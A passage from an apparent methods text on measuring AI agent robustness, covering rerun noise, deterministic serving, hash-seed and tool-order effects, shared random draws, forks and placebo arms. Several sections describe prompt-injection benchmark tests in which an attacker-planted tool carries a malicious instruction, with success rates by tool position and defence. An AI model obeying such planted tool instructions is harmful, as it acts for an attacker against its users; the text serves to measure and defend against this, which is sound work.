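The same problem affects explanations of why a perturbation works. Karamchandani and colleagues gave neutrally named tools explicitly threatening names in one of their security tests, which had three runs per case in every arm. GPT-5-mini then obeyed the hidden malicious instruction 11.0 points less often, with an interval from 6.6 to 15.6. The threatening words may have made the model more cautious, but the new names were also longer and capitalized differently, so they added an arm with harmless names of the same form. Those names lowered the rate by 8.5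 points. Repeating the original two arms would have made the 11-point estimate more precise without showing whether the words or the form of the names caused the drop.

Long tasks need more runs under this design because their outcomes vary more between reruns. When Chen and colleagues reran single tool calls, the reruns disagreed on about 1% of outcomes or fewer, whereas reruns of the long coding tasks described earlier disagreed on more than 20%. Chen and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to agents whose errors build up over many steps. With 150 tasks, five runs per arm and a v of 0.1125, the standard error of the average gap is 1.7 points, which is precise enough for many purposes.

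Interleaving the clean and perturbed runs helps protect against a server slowdown that affects only one condition, which repeating the runs doesn't do. Such a slowdown could shift every scenario's score in the same direction, and a sign-flip test would then give a significant result. Timing scores such as turn-taking are especially vulnerable. Chen and colleagues stopped an experiment if the provider reported a different model, but that check doesn't detect a slow server.

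Repeating a whole experiment helps show how much its conclusions depend on the particular set of runs. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) did this for robot-control policies under combined perturbations. It counts failures that emerge only when perturbations are combined and failures that the combination cancels out, then subtracts one rate from the other. For one policy, the original difference was −7.0 points, with an interval from −13.5 to −0.5. In an independent repeat it was −3.0, because the two rates had each moved by about 2 points in opposite directions. A smaller effect for another policy also stopped being significant, but the larger differences persisted.

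## Experiments that fix temperature, seeds and hidden settings

Repeating runs averages out run-to-run noise, but it takes a lot of compute. Many evaluators instead try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed. On most servers, this doesn't make runs identical. Where it does, the results can still depend on unreported details, such as the order in which the agent's tools are listed.

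### What temperature and seeds control

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The server divides the scores by the temperature, T, and makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T). If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens using pseudorandom numbers determined by the sampling seed.

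Fixing the temperature and seed does not fix the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. If those scores differ slightly between two runs of the same prompt, the runs can produce different tokens even with the same seed. This can also happen at temperature zero if the top two tokens are nearly tied.

Commercial services offer limited control over temperature and seeds. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a fixed seed makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a fingerprint that identifies its server configuration, but responses can differ even when the fingerprint, the seed and everything else match, according to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on the company's forum reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed and left it out of its newer interface. According to Anthropic's *Migration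 guide*, the service rejects any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Evaluators who test these models have to rely on repeated runs.

### Why results vary at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so changing the order of the terms changes the scores' last digits.

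The server's software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. A batch is the group of requests that the server handles together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. People often attribute the changing order to a processor's parallel cores finishing at unpredictable times, but the lab found that this isn't the cause in ordinary use. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

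The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

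Load can also change whether an answer is correct. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at three server loads. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Each problem took a single reply, whereas an agent's run chains many replies, which gives small differences more chances to affect the outcome.

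Besides batching, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes varying results to the cache that lets a server reuse work from earlier prompts. In security tests by Bounite and Iklassov, two copies of the same server with identical settings produced different outcomes on 116 of 397 cases. One copy had compiled its program afresh, and the other had loaded it from a cache. The researchers suspect the copies used different calculation routines, but they didn't test this. A service that routes requests among many machines could therefore give varying results even under constant load.

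### What deterministic serving costs

The lab's first deterministic server took 55 seconds on a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. Developers have since built deterministic modes into two widely used open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM. The mode described in vLLM's *Batch invariance* runs on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors.

These modes can be slow because they use one conservative routine for each type of calculation. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven requests in a batch needed deterministic output, but total throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than the conservative approach. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own system took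 1.04 to 1.17 times. Their system keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the few values that determine which routine the server picks. By late 2026, an evaluator with an open-weight model and suitable hardware could therefore get deterministic output with little slowdown.

A server's built-in deterministic mode is still worth checking. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes on two servers, with two configurations of each, and compared the raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks and the use of the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched every time, but on Gemma3-4B all four produced mismatches. Most tiny mismatches won't change the chosen token, so the texts would differ less often than the scores. Qin and colleagues also built their own server with a formal proof of determinism. It passed all 5,488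 comparisons but ran more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Determinism makes robustness results easy to misread. If identical reruns always agree, the rerun floor is zero, and every flip between the clean and perturbed arms comes from a change in the input. But when a model gives two tokens nearly equal probability, almost any edit can change which one it picks, so adding a space to the prompt might flip as many outcomes as the perturbation does. A flip then shows that the perturbation changed this result, but not that it makes failure more likely in general. To test for a general effect, evaluators need to compare the perturbation with other edits that shouldn't matter.

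### The hash seed

Bounite and Iklassov made such a change on Agent Security Bench. They call hidden settings like this one "content-free state". Hidden settings are details of a run that the reported claim doesn't mention.

The version of the benchmark they used has 400 cases. In each, an agent with a role such as financial analyst has two ordinary tools and a third tool, planted by an attacker, with a malicious instruction in its description. The attack normally succeeds if the agent calls the third tool. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack succeeds.

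One study tested seven open-weight agents at temperature zero, on servers that handled one request at a time so that batches couldn't vary. When a run was repeated on the same server with the same hash seed, every agent's outcomes matched its first run on all 400 cases. The hash seed, which is separate from the model's sampling seed, is a number Python uses to scramble how it stores text, as protection against a type of cyberattack. Python picks a new one every time a program starts unless someone sets it.

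Changing the hash seed changed Llama-3.1-8B's outcome on 14.2% of cases for the average pair of seeds and 17.0% for the most different pair. Its attack success rate varied by only 5 percentage points over five seeds because most of the changes cancelled out. Between one pair of seeds, Gemma-3-27B's outcome changed on 7% of cases while its attack success rate stayed at exactly 8.2%.

The cause was a single step in the harness that puts the names of the three tools into a Python set, which has no fixed order, and then turns the set into the list the agent sees. The hash seed determines the order of that list. In one case, with the agent acting as a psychological counsellor, the attack failed under a seed that put the attacker's tool last and succeeded under another that put it first.

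Bounite and Iklassov confirmed this with 20,770 comparisons, each of the same case under two different hash seeds. In 5,439 comparisons, both seeds produced the same tool order, and the outcome never changed. All 1,313 changes in outcome occurred in the other 15,331, where the tool order differed. If tool order had no effect, about 344 of the changes would be expected in the first group. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, lists tools in a fixed order, and changing the hash seed there altered none of 397 outcomes.

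A robustness test that starts a new program for each arm would usually give the arms different hash seeds. With an agent like Llama-3.1-8B on a deterministic server, about one case in seven would then flip even under a harmless perturbation. Commercial services add their own noise, which makes this effect hard to detect. Identical runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash through its service disagreed on 13.8% of cases, and Bounite and Iklassov couldn't separate the seed's effect from that noise.

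### Why sorting the tools doesn't solve the problem

Sorting the tools alphabetically keeps their order constant, but it creates a bias on this benchmark. The attacker's tools all have names that start with a capital letter, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while the ordinary tools have lowercase names. Computers normally sort capitals before lowercase letters, so sorting always puts the attacker's tool first, and reverse sorting always puts it last.

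| Agent | Outcomes changed between two hash seeds | Range of success rate over seeds | Success rate, attacker's tool last | Success rate, attacker's tool first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 points | 29.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 points | 60.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 points | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 points | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 points | 18.8% | 25.2% |
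| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 points | 11.0% | 9.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 118 times with the attacker's tool last and 193 times with it first, a difference of almost 19 percentage points. Of the 93 cases that changed, 84 went from failure to success. Sorting moves the attacker's tool to the top in every case, while different hash seeds move it up in some cases and down in others, so the seeds' effects largely cancel out.

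Comparisons between agents also depend on tool order. Llama-3.1-8B looks 12.6 points more vulnerable than Mistral-Nemo-12B when the attacker's tool comes first, but the two are only 0.4 points apart when it comes last.

Repeated runs can't reveal this bias, because a sorted list is the same every time. Sorting could also distort tests that rename tools, such as those of Karamchandani and colleagues. If the harness sorts by name, renaming the tools can also change their order, and the measured effect will then include both changes.

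Each fixed order is appropriate for some purposes. If an attacker can choose where a tool appears in the list, the relevant figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 48.2%. If a product always lists its tools in one order, an evaluator should test that order.

### Recorded random orders

When the claim isn't about a particular tool order, Bounite and Iklassov recommend giving each case its own random order. The evaluator draws a random key before the experiment, and the harness uses the key and the case's identifier to shuffle that case's tools. Anyone with the key can recreate every order, and neither the hash seed nor the naming style affects the orders.

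With this method, changing the hash seed altered no outcomes for any of the seven agents. Under the benchmark's original method, the same change altered between 7 and 59 of each agent's 400 outcomes. For three agents, Bounite and Iklassov repeated a run with the same key on another machine four days later and got identical outcomes.

The agents remain sensitive to tool order. Two keys give Llama-3.1-8B different outcomes on 13.6% of cases, about as many as two hash seeds do. But since the orders are now random, an evaluator can average over them and calculate the remaining error. A disagreement rate of 13.6% gives a v of 0.068, so the attack success rate from one run has a standard deviation of √(0.068/400), or 1.3 points. Averaging over eight keys reduces this to about 0.5 points. The average attack success rate over twelve keys was 38.1%, between the rates for the two sorted orders.

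Both arms should also use the same keys. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 1.6 points higher under the first six keys than under the next six. If one arm used the first six and the other used the next six, the measured effect would include that difference.

### Null pairs and planted effects

Bounite and Iklassov checked their methods on comparisons where they knew the right answer. In a null pair, both runs use the same undefended agent, so any difference is noise. They compared the variation in attack success rates with what the variance formula predicts if cases vary independently.

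Averaged over the seven agents, the variance under different hash seeds was 1.7 times the prediction for independent cases. In simulations with independent cases, a ratio that high occurred only 1.6% of the time. With a separate random order for each case, the ratio was 0.9. The variance was probably higher under hash seeds because a single seed orders all the lists. The 40 cases for each role share the same two ordinary tools, so a seed that places those two late will put the attacker's tool first in many of the 40 cases at once. An evaluator who treats the cases as independent would underestimate the standard error, which is about 1.3 times their estimate.

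For the second check, they planted effects of known size. They took twelve runs of an undefended agent, each under a different key, and randomly assigned six to each arm. Then they chose cases at random and marked the attack in those cases as failed in every run of one arm, as if a defence had stopped it. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size and counted how often each test detected the effect. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the agent most sensitive to tool order.

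| Planted effect | One run per arm, McNemar's test | Four runs per arm, randomization test | Six runs per arm, randomization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.8% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| 2 points | 12.8% | 27.6% | 74.5% |
| 3 points | 29.5% | 65.0% | 100% |
| 5 points | 69.2% | 100% | 100% |

The randomization test shuffles the labels "defended" and "undefended" among whole runs. Six runs per arm give 924 possible assignments. Because the test shuffles whole runs rather than individual cases, it remains valid when cases within a run vary together. McNemar's test does not account for that dependence.

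Most of the improvement comes from the extra runs rather than the choice of test. With v = 0.068 and six runs per arm, the earlier planning rule predicts 76% power for a 2-point effect and 98% for a 3-point effect, close to the simulated figures. Four runs per arm do worse than the rule predicts because eight runs can be split into two arms of four in only 70 ways. The smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and the next is above 0.05, so the test detects an effect only when the true split gives the largest difference.

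These simulations make the test look somewhat better than it is. All the replicates reuse the same twelve runs, and each planted effect stops the same attacks in every run, whereas a real defence might stop an attack only some of the time.

### A small effect that single runs couldn't settle

The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result to keep the agent on it. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 points with another. Undefended runs of the same agent differ by up to 5 points between seeds, so neither result is convincing.

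Bounite and Iklassov then averaged over recorded random orders. With a different set of six keys for each arm, the attack success rate was 3.2 points lower in the defended arm than in the undefended arm. This understated the effect because the undefended arm's keys happened to give lower attack success rates. With the same eight keys in both arms, the difference was 4.6 points. Bounite and Iklassov treated both experiments as exploratory because they had extended them after seeing earlier results.

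For the final test, they fixed the design and analysis in advance and used eight new keys in both arms. The attack success rate fell under all eight keys, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. A sign-flip test on the eight differences gives a p-value of 2/256, or 0.016 after correction for testing two agents. The 95% interval, based on the spread of the eight differences, is about 4.1 to 5.5 points for these 400 cases.

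Results for the second agent, Qwen3.5-9B, show why shared orders matter. With different keys in each arm, the sandwich defence appeared to raise the agent's attack success rate by 1.2 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.013. More than half of that increase came from the difference between the two sets of keys. In the final test, the increase was 0.3 points and not significant.

### Typical noise or the worst case

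Bounite and Iklassov also propose a much stricter test, the margin test. The evaluator runs each arm with two hash seeds and adds the share of outcomes that change between seeds in one arm to the share that change in the other. This sum is the margin. The evaluator attributes an effect to the defence only if it exceeds the margin under both seeds. For the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, 59 of 400 outcomes changed in the undefended arm and 44 of 400 in the defended arm, so the margin is 103/400, or 25.8 points, and an effect of 4.8 points cannot pass.

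The randomization test compares an effect with the typical net change that random settings produce. The margin test compares it with the total number of changes, as if all of them could go against the effect at once. Changes can mostly go in one direction, as when sorting moved 84 of 93 changed outcomes the same way.

The margin test guards against a developer who picks a favourable seed or tool order, and it also works when nobody randomized the setting. But it misses many real effects. On Llama-3.1-8B it detected none of the planted effects, even those of 10 points. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the attack success rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points, both below the margin of 21.0, even though the undefended rate varied by only 1.8 points over four seeds. Adding more cases wouldn't help much, because the margin is a proportion and doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows.

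Only five of the 18 combinations of agent and defence passed. The clearest pass was a warning placed around the user's task, which lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points, against a margin of 6.2. The randomization test is the better choice for an ordinary robustness test, where the evaluator draws the settings and has no stake in the result. The margin test makes more sense for judging someone else's published result.

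### Crashed runs

Agent Security Bench records only whether an attack succeeded, so it counts a crashed run as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly launched four runs with requests in a format that the models' servers didn't accept. The servers rejected all 400 requests in each run, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, the same score a perfectly secure agent would get.

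Partial failures are harder to notice. When one defence put markers around the user's task, the server rejected 64 to 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 cases, compared with four without the defence. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. But the benchmark reported 30.5% without the defence and 30.0% with it, so the defence appeared to have no effect.

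In a robustness test, the same scoring rule would usually exaggerate the damage, because a crashed run counts as a failed task. Evaluators should record crashes as a third outcome and report their share in each arm. Whether to exclude them depends on the cause. If a perturbed tool response crashes the harness, the failure is a real effect of the perturbation, because the harness is part of the agent. If the model's server goes down for unrelated reasons, evaluators should repeat the run. When the cause is unclear, they can calculate the result both ways. In one of the runs with markers, the attack succeeded in 120 of the 329 cases that the server accepted, so the rate over all 400 cases could be between 30.0% and 47.8%.

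Runs in which the agent takes no action also need their own category, because stopping attacks by stopping the agent from working is a poor kind of security. Of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B, 76 ended without the agent calling any tool, so many of them failed because the agent had stopped working.

### Timing, versions, folders and machines

Some settings change during an experiment. Suppose an evaluator finishes 800 clean runs before starting 800 perturbed ones, and a server problem lowers the success rate by 8 points during the last quarter of the experiment. Half of the perturbed runs and none of the clean ones fall in that period, which creates a false gap of 4 points. Under the earlier plan for the booking agent, that gap would count as significant harm.

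Interleaving the two arms, as that plan does, prevents this. A quarter of the runs in each arm then fall in the bad period, both arms lose about 2 points, and the gap between them stays about the same. If the evaluator runs a task's two versions back to back, their order should be random, because the second run may benefit from work that the server cached during the first.

Updates cause the same problem. OpenAI may change its server configuration a few times a year, which changes the fingerprint. The harness can also change, and Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes scores that shift between a Tuesday and a Thursday because an extension updated itself. Evaluators should save the model version, any fingerprint and the harness version with every run. If one of these changes midway, evaluators can compare the arms separately before and after the change, provided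 they interleaved the runs.

The agent may also react to the machine it runs on. Microsoft tested whether coding agents would choose its Azure cloud service when the prompt didn't name a provider. The agent chose Azure, but its username, "azureuser", appeared in every file path. In folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept) or "test", agents tended to skip authentication and simplify error handling. Several models wrote the same program in .NET on Windows and in Python or Node.js on Linux. These are anecdotes without published measurements, but the precaution is easy. Both arms should use the same neutral path, because a folder called "perturbed" would give the agent a clue that the clean arm lacks.

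Computing resources can affect results more directly. A container with too little memory can kill a program that would have finished on a larger machine, and a slow processor can push a run past its time limit. Using the same limits in both arms doesn't fully solve this. If a perturbation makes the agent take more steps, a tight limit will turn some slow successes into failures, and the measured gap will be larger than under a generous limit. Evaluators should match the limits to those the agent will have in real use, and report them.

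### When to fix a setting and when to vary it

The perturbation should be the only setting that differs systematically between the two arms. Evaluators can ensure this by fixing every other setting at one value or by using the same set of random values for it in both arms. Which is better depends on what they want to claim.

Evaluators should fix a setting that is part of the product. This usually includes the model version, the harness, the computing limits and the temperature. Setting temperature to zero for reproducibility can mean testing a different agent. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved far fewer coding tasks at temperature zero. Fixing a seed helps with debugging because a developer can replay a failure exactly. For measuring a robustness gap, however, a single fixed seed provides only one draw, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the run.

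Evaluators should vary any setting that might affect the outcome if nobody chose it deliberately or if it will differ between users. Tool order is the clearest example. Bounite and Iklassov suggest at least eight random orders when the expected effect is small. On their hardware, one pass through the 400 cases took between 0.5 and 2.4 hours of processor time, so eight passes in each arm took 8 to 38 hours in total. An evaluator without that much processor time can first change one setting at a time on the clean tasks, then vary only the settings that change outcomes more often than identical reruns do.

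Averaging over a setting can still hide an important difference. With each of the eight keys in the sandwich test, the attacker's tool came first in some cases and last in others. The eight results agree closely, but they don't show whether the defence works equally well in both positions. A company whose product always lists third-party tools first would need to test the defence in that order.

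## Designs in which both runs share random draws or a common history

Bounite and Iklassov gave both arms the same random tool orders, so neither arm could get a more favorable set by chance. Evaluators can also use the same random numbers to sample the model's tokens in both arms. A more thorough approach is to save a single run just before the perturbation, then continue it several times with the change and several times without.

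### One random number for two runs

Suppose a booking agent's search finds no flights, and rewording the user's request slightly changes how the agent reacts. The agent chooses among three tokens with these probabilities.

| Next token | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| retry | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ask | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| stop | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If each run draws its own random number, the two runs pick the same token only 35% of the time. Simulation researchers reduce this kind of noise by using the same draws on both sides of a comparison, a technique called common random numbers.

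The simplest way to share random draws is inverse-transform sampling. The sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. It then picks the token whose segment contains a random number, and both runs use the same number. Suppose that in the clean arm, "retry" runs from 0 to 0.5, "ask" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "stop" from 0.8 to 1, while in the perturbed arm the boundaries are at 0.4 and 0.7. If the shared number is 0.62, both runs ask the user. If it is 0.45, the clean run retries and the perturbed run asks. The runs disagree only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.7 and 0.8, so they match 80% of the time.

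Reordering the tokens would remove half of that disagreement. "Ask" is equally likely in both arms, but its segment has moved because the segment before it became shorter. If "ask" were at the end of the line, the runs would match 90% of the time.

No method can make the two runs agree more than 90% of the time in this example. The probability that both runs pick a given token is at most the smaller of its two probabilities, and these minimums sum to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2. This limit equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 0.1 in the example. Maximal coupling always reaches the limit. With probability 0.9, the sampler draws one token from the part that the two distributions share and gives it to both runs. Otherwise it draws each run's token from the rest of that run's distribution, so the clean run retries and the perturbed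 run stops. The sampler therefore needs both distributions at the same time.

Gumbel-max sampling draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is still chosen with its usual probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains that fixing these random numbers fixes the model's output for a given prompt. An evaluator can then reuse the same numbers after changing the prompt. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) shows that the two runs don't have to exchange their distributions. If their token distributions are a total variation distance d apart, the runs pick the same token with probability at least (1−d)/(1+d). *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free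 Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) proves this bound for image generation, but it holds for any two distributions.

| Method | Same token in the example | Needs both distributions at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 35% | No |
| Inverse-transform | 80% | No |
| Gumbel-max | 87% (at least 82% by the bound) | No |
| Maximal coupling | 90% | Yes |

In all four methods, each arm considered alone still picks tokens with its normal probabilities, so sharing draws doesn't change p, q or the expected gap.

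### How much it saves

Sharing draws does change the variance of the gap. For one clean run and one perturbed run of a task,

variance of the difference = p(1−p) + q(1−q) − 2 × covariance of the two outcomes.

If the success rate is p = 0.6 in the clean arm and q = 0.5 in the perturbed arm, the difference between two outcomes has a variance of 0.49 when the arms use separate draws. In the best case for shared draws, any draws that lead to success in the perturbed arm also lead to success in the clean arm. The outcomes then differ on 10% of draws and the variance falls to 0.09, so the evaluator needs less than a fifth as many runs for the same precision. When outcomes in the two arms have equal variance, the share of runs saved equals the correlation between them.

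Sharing random draws reduces the number of samples needed more when the systems being compared are similar. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared pairs of models that shared Gumbel numbers. For two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about computer science, shared draws needed 40% fewer samples than independent draws to reach the same error. The reduction reached 75% for closely similar models and was almost zero for very different ones. Sharing the draws required no extra computation.

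A robustness test compares the same model on two prompts, which should help if the perturbation is mild. But the 40% figure comes from single-letter answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar patterns on mathematics and programming problems, which need longer answers, though an agent's run is much longer than those.

Evaluators who share draws can't use the flip identity, because it assumes independent runs. In the best case above, the arms disagree on 10% of draws, while independent reruns within each arm disagree about half the time. Subtracting that rerun floor would give a nonsensical excess of about −39 points. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a related problem with win rates, which measure how often one model's answer beats another's. Two versions of a model tied for first with separate draws, but one ranked first alone with shared draws.

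The number of flips also depends on the sampler. In the three-token example, a third of the clean runs that ask become runs that stop when perturbed under inverse-transform sampling. None do under maximal coupling, although the probabilities are the same. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that a model's probabilities alone don't determine what a particular run would have produced after a change. Shared draws are therefore useful for estimating the average gap, but they can't establish which individual successes the perturbation destroyed.

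### Large vocabularies and long runs

Inverse-transform sampling produces matching tokens much less often when the vocabulary is realistically large. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, derived its exact rate of agreement and tested it on artificial distributions. With 32 tokens and a total variation distance of 0.179, the two draws matched 41% of the time, compared with 82% for maximal coupling. In another set of tests, with the distance held at 0.18, agreement fell from 63% with 32 tokens to 0.4% with 100,000, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%. Inverse-transform sampling lays the tokens' probabilities end to end as segments of a line. Small changes in many probabilities add up along that line, so a later token's segments in the two distributions no longer overlap.

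Mahale recommends maximal coupling, which requires one extra model calculation per step. Gumbel-max sampling may be a better compromise because neither run needs the other's distribution. When the two distributions are a distance of 0.18 apart, it guarantees at least 69% agreement, regardless of vocabulary size.

Mahale also recommends calculating each draw from a fixed key, such as the run, step and repeat number. An ordinary random number generator produces numbers in sequence, so if one run makes an extra call, its later draws no longer match the other run's. Mahale cautions that the study did not run these methods on a language model, and that all of its rates except maximal coupling's depend on how the artificial distributions were built.

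Even maximal coupling loses its benefit over a long run. If the two distributions differ by 0.01 at every token, the runs stay identical for 100 tokens 37% of the time and for 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. Once one token differs, the runs have different contexts and their distributions grow further apart. The shared random number for token 500 might then produce a file name in one run and a comma in the other. Coding agents typically diverged within the first few percent of a run even with identical prompts, so an evaluator who rewords the prompt can expect the outcomes to be nearly independent by the end.

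Shared draws help more when the perturbation comes late. If the server is deterministic and two runs use the same draws, but the search tool times out at step 20 in only one of them, the runs are identical for the first 19 steps. Any later differences are due to the timeout.

Most hosted models don't let evaluators reuse the model's random draws across runs. Doing so requires either the next-token probabilities or control over the sampler, and the calculation of those probabilities must be reproducible, which a seed doesn't guarantee. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four comparable responses matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. With a hosted model, evaluators can still share the randomness they control, such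 as which tool calls fail and when.

### Forking a run at the fault

A fork needs no control over the model's random draws. The evaluator runs the booking agent until just before its first search, saves the state, and restores it many times. The evaluator makes the search time out in half of the continuations and lets it work in the rest. If 4 of 10 continuations succeed with the timeout and 7 of 10 without it, a timeout at that point lowers the success rate by an estimated 30 percentage points.

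Forking a run helps because both arms then have the same past. Suppose half of the agent's runs reach the search on a promising path, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half on a poor one, with a 0.3 chance. The overall success rate is 0.6, and a single outcome has a variance of 0.24. Differences between the two paths account for 0.09 of this variance, which the fork removes from the comparison. The other 0.15 comes from what happens after the search, so the evaluator still needs to average over repeated continuations.

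*RippleCP* (2026) uses forks to measure when coding agents benefit from saving their work. Its two branches start from a common state, receive the same injected failure, and recover in random order. Saving a state took only about 4 seconds and restoring it about 10, and a typical saved state took up 14 megabytes. The saved state contains the files and the conversation but not running processes or open tool sessions, so it would not be enough for a task that depends on a running server.

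A fork alone doesn't show that the change caused a difference in outcome. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines a fork as one declared change from a frozen state, and says that a study must still declare its repeats, its randomization and anything else that might differ between the branches. An easily overlooked difference arises when the evaluator compares restored runs that have the fault with the original run that didn't, because restoring the state might itself have affected the outcome.

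### A placebo arm

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo arm to separate the effect of a repair from run-to-run randomness. It studies repairs instead of faults, but the design is the same. An agent fails while handling refunds, recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the record of the run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. In the placebo arm, they restore the state in the same way but repeat the agent's original action, then let it continue another five times. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate in the placebo arm.

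The placebo accounts for the agent's chance of recovering from that point without help and for any effect of being restarted. Canale and Soulis say that it also captures sampling variance, but it does so only on average. Subtracting a second average of five runs adds noise. If both arms have a 50% chance of success, the score for a single failure has a standard error of 32 percentage points.

Thirteen diagnosers were tested on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 did best, with a score of 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63). After the actions it proposed, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, so the agent would have recovered on its own only about 4.5% of the time at the steps Grok chose. None of the 78 comparisons between diagnosers was significant after Holm's correction.

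Restarting at a random step, with no repair, led to success 27.7% of the time. An agent that restarts early remakes most of its decisions, and some of those attempts go better, so without a placebo, restarting would look like a useful repair method. After subtracting the placebo, the score was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2 to 0. That interval is too narrow for two independent sets of five continuations, so the two arms probably shared most of their runs, which makes the near-zero score less reassuring. The 27.7% is still good evidence that restarts need a control.

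In one late-refund case, the agent failed because it sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven diagnosers replaced the email with one that succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. The score is therefore 80 points, with an exact-test p-value just under 0.05. Another diagnoser changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with its placebo. Its score is −60 points, but the p-value is 0.17, so the apparent harm could be due to chance.

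The study also includes a small test comparing a reworded prompt with a rerun of the original. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures again with the same prompt, its score fell from 37.1 to 33.5, and it chose the same step as in its first attempt 74% of the time. With a reworded prompt, it scored 30.6 and matched its first choice 71% of the time. The rewording may have had a small effect, but neither drop was significant, and most of the changed choices would have occurred without it.

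A placebo also solves a problem that Mahale demonstrates with a four-step toy agent. The second step retrieves a result, which is right half the time, and the fourth acts on it, reversing it one time in ten. The first and third steps do nothing. The score is the average of the second and fourth steps, each counted as 1 or 0. If the first step of a run that scored 1 is redrawn, and every later step is redrawn as well, the expected score drops to 0.5. Redrawing from the retrieval step onward produces the same drop, so the useless first step appears just as important as the retrieval.

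The error comes from comparing fresh continuations with one lucky original run. A placebo that keeps the original first step and redraws the rest also averages 0.5, so the effect is zero. For the retrieval, the placebo averages 0.95, so the effect is −0.45.

Reusing the original draws for the later steps also distinguishes the retrieval from the useless steps, but not in every run. In about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the result, the retrieval's two contributions cancel, and its measured effect is exactly zero. So a measured effect of zero in a single run with shared draws doesn't show that the step had no influence.

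### Is the restored state the same?

Both arms of a fork start from the same restored state, so an error in restoring it affects them equally. The comparison is still fair, but it describes a situation the agent was never in. Canale and Soulis guard against this by repeating all the earlier actions and requiring every tool response to match the recorded one byte for byte. This is feasible because their simulated shop is deterministic.

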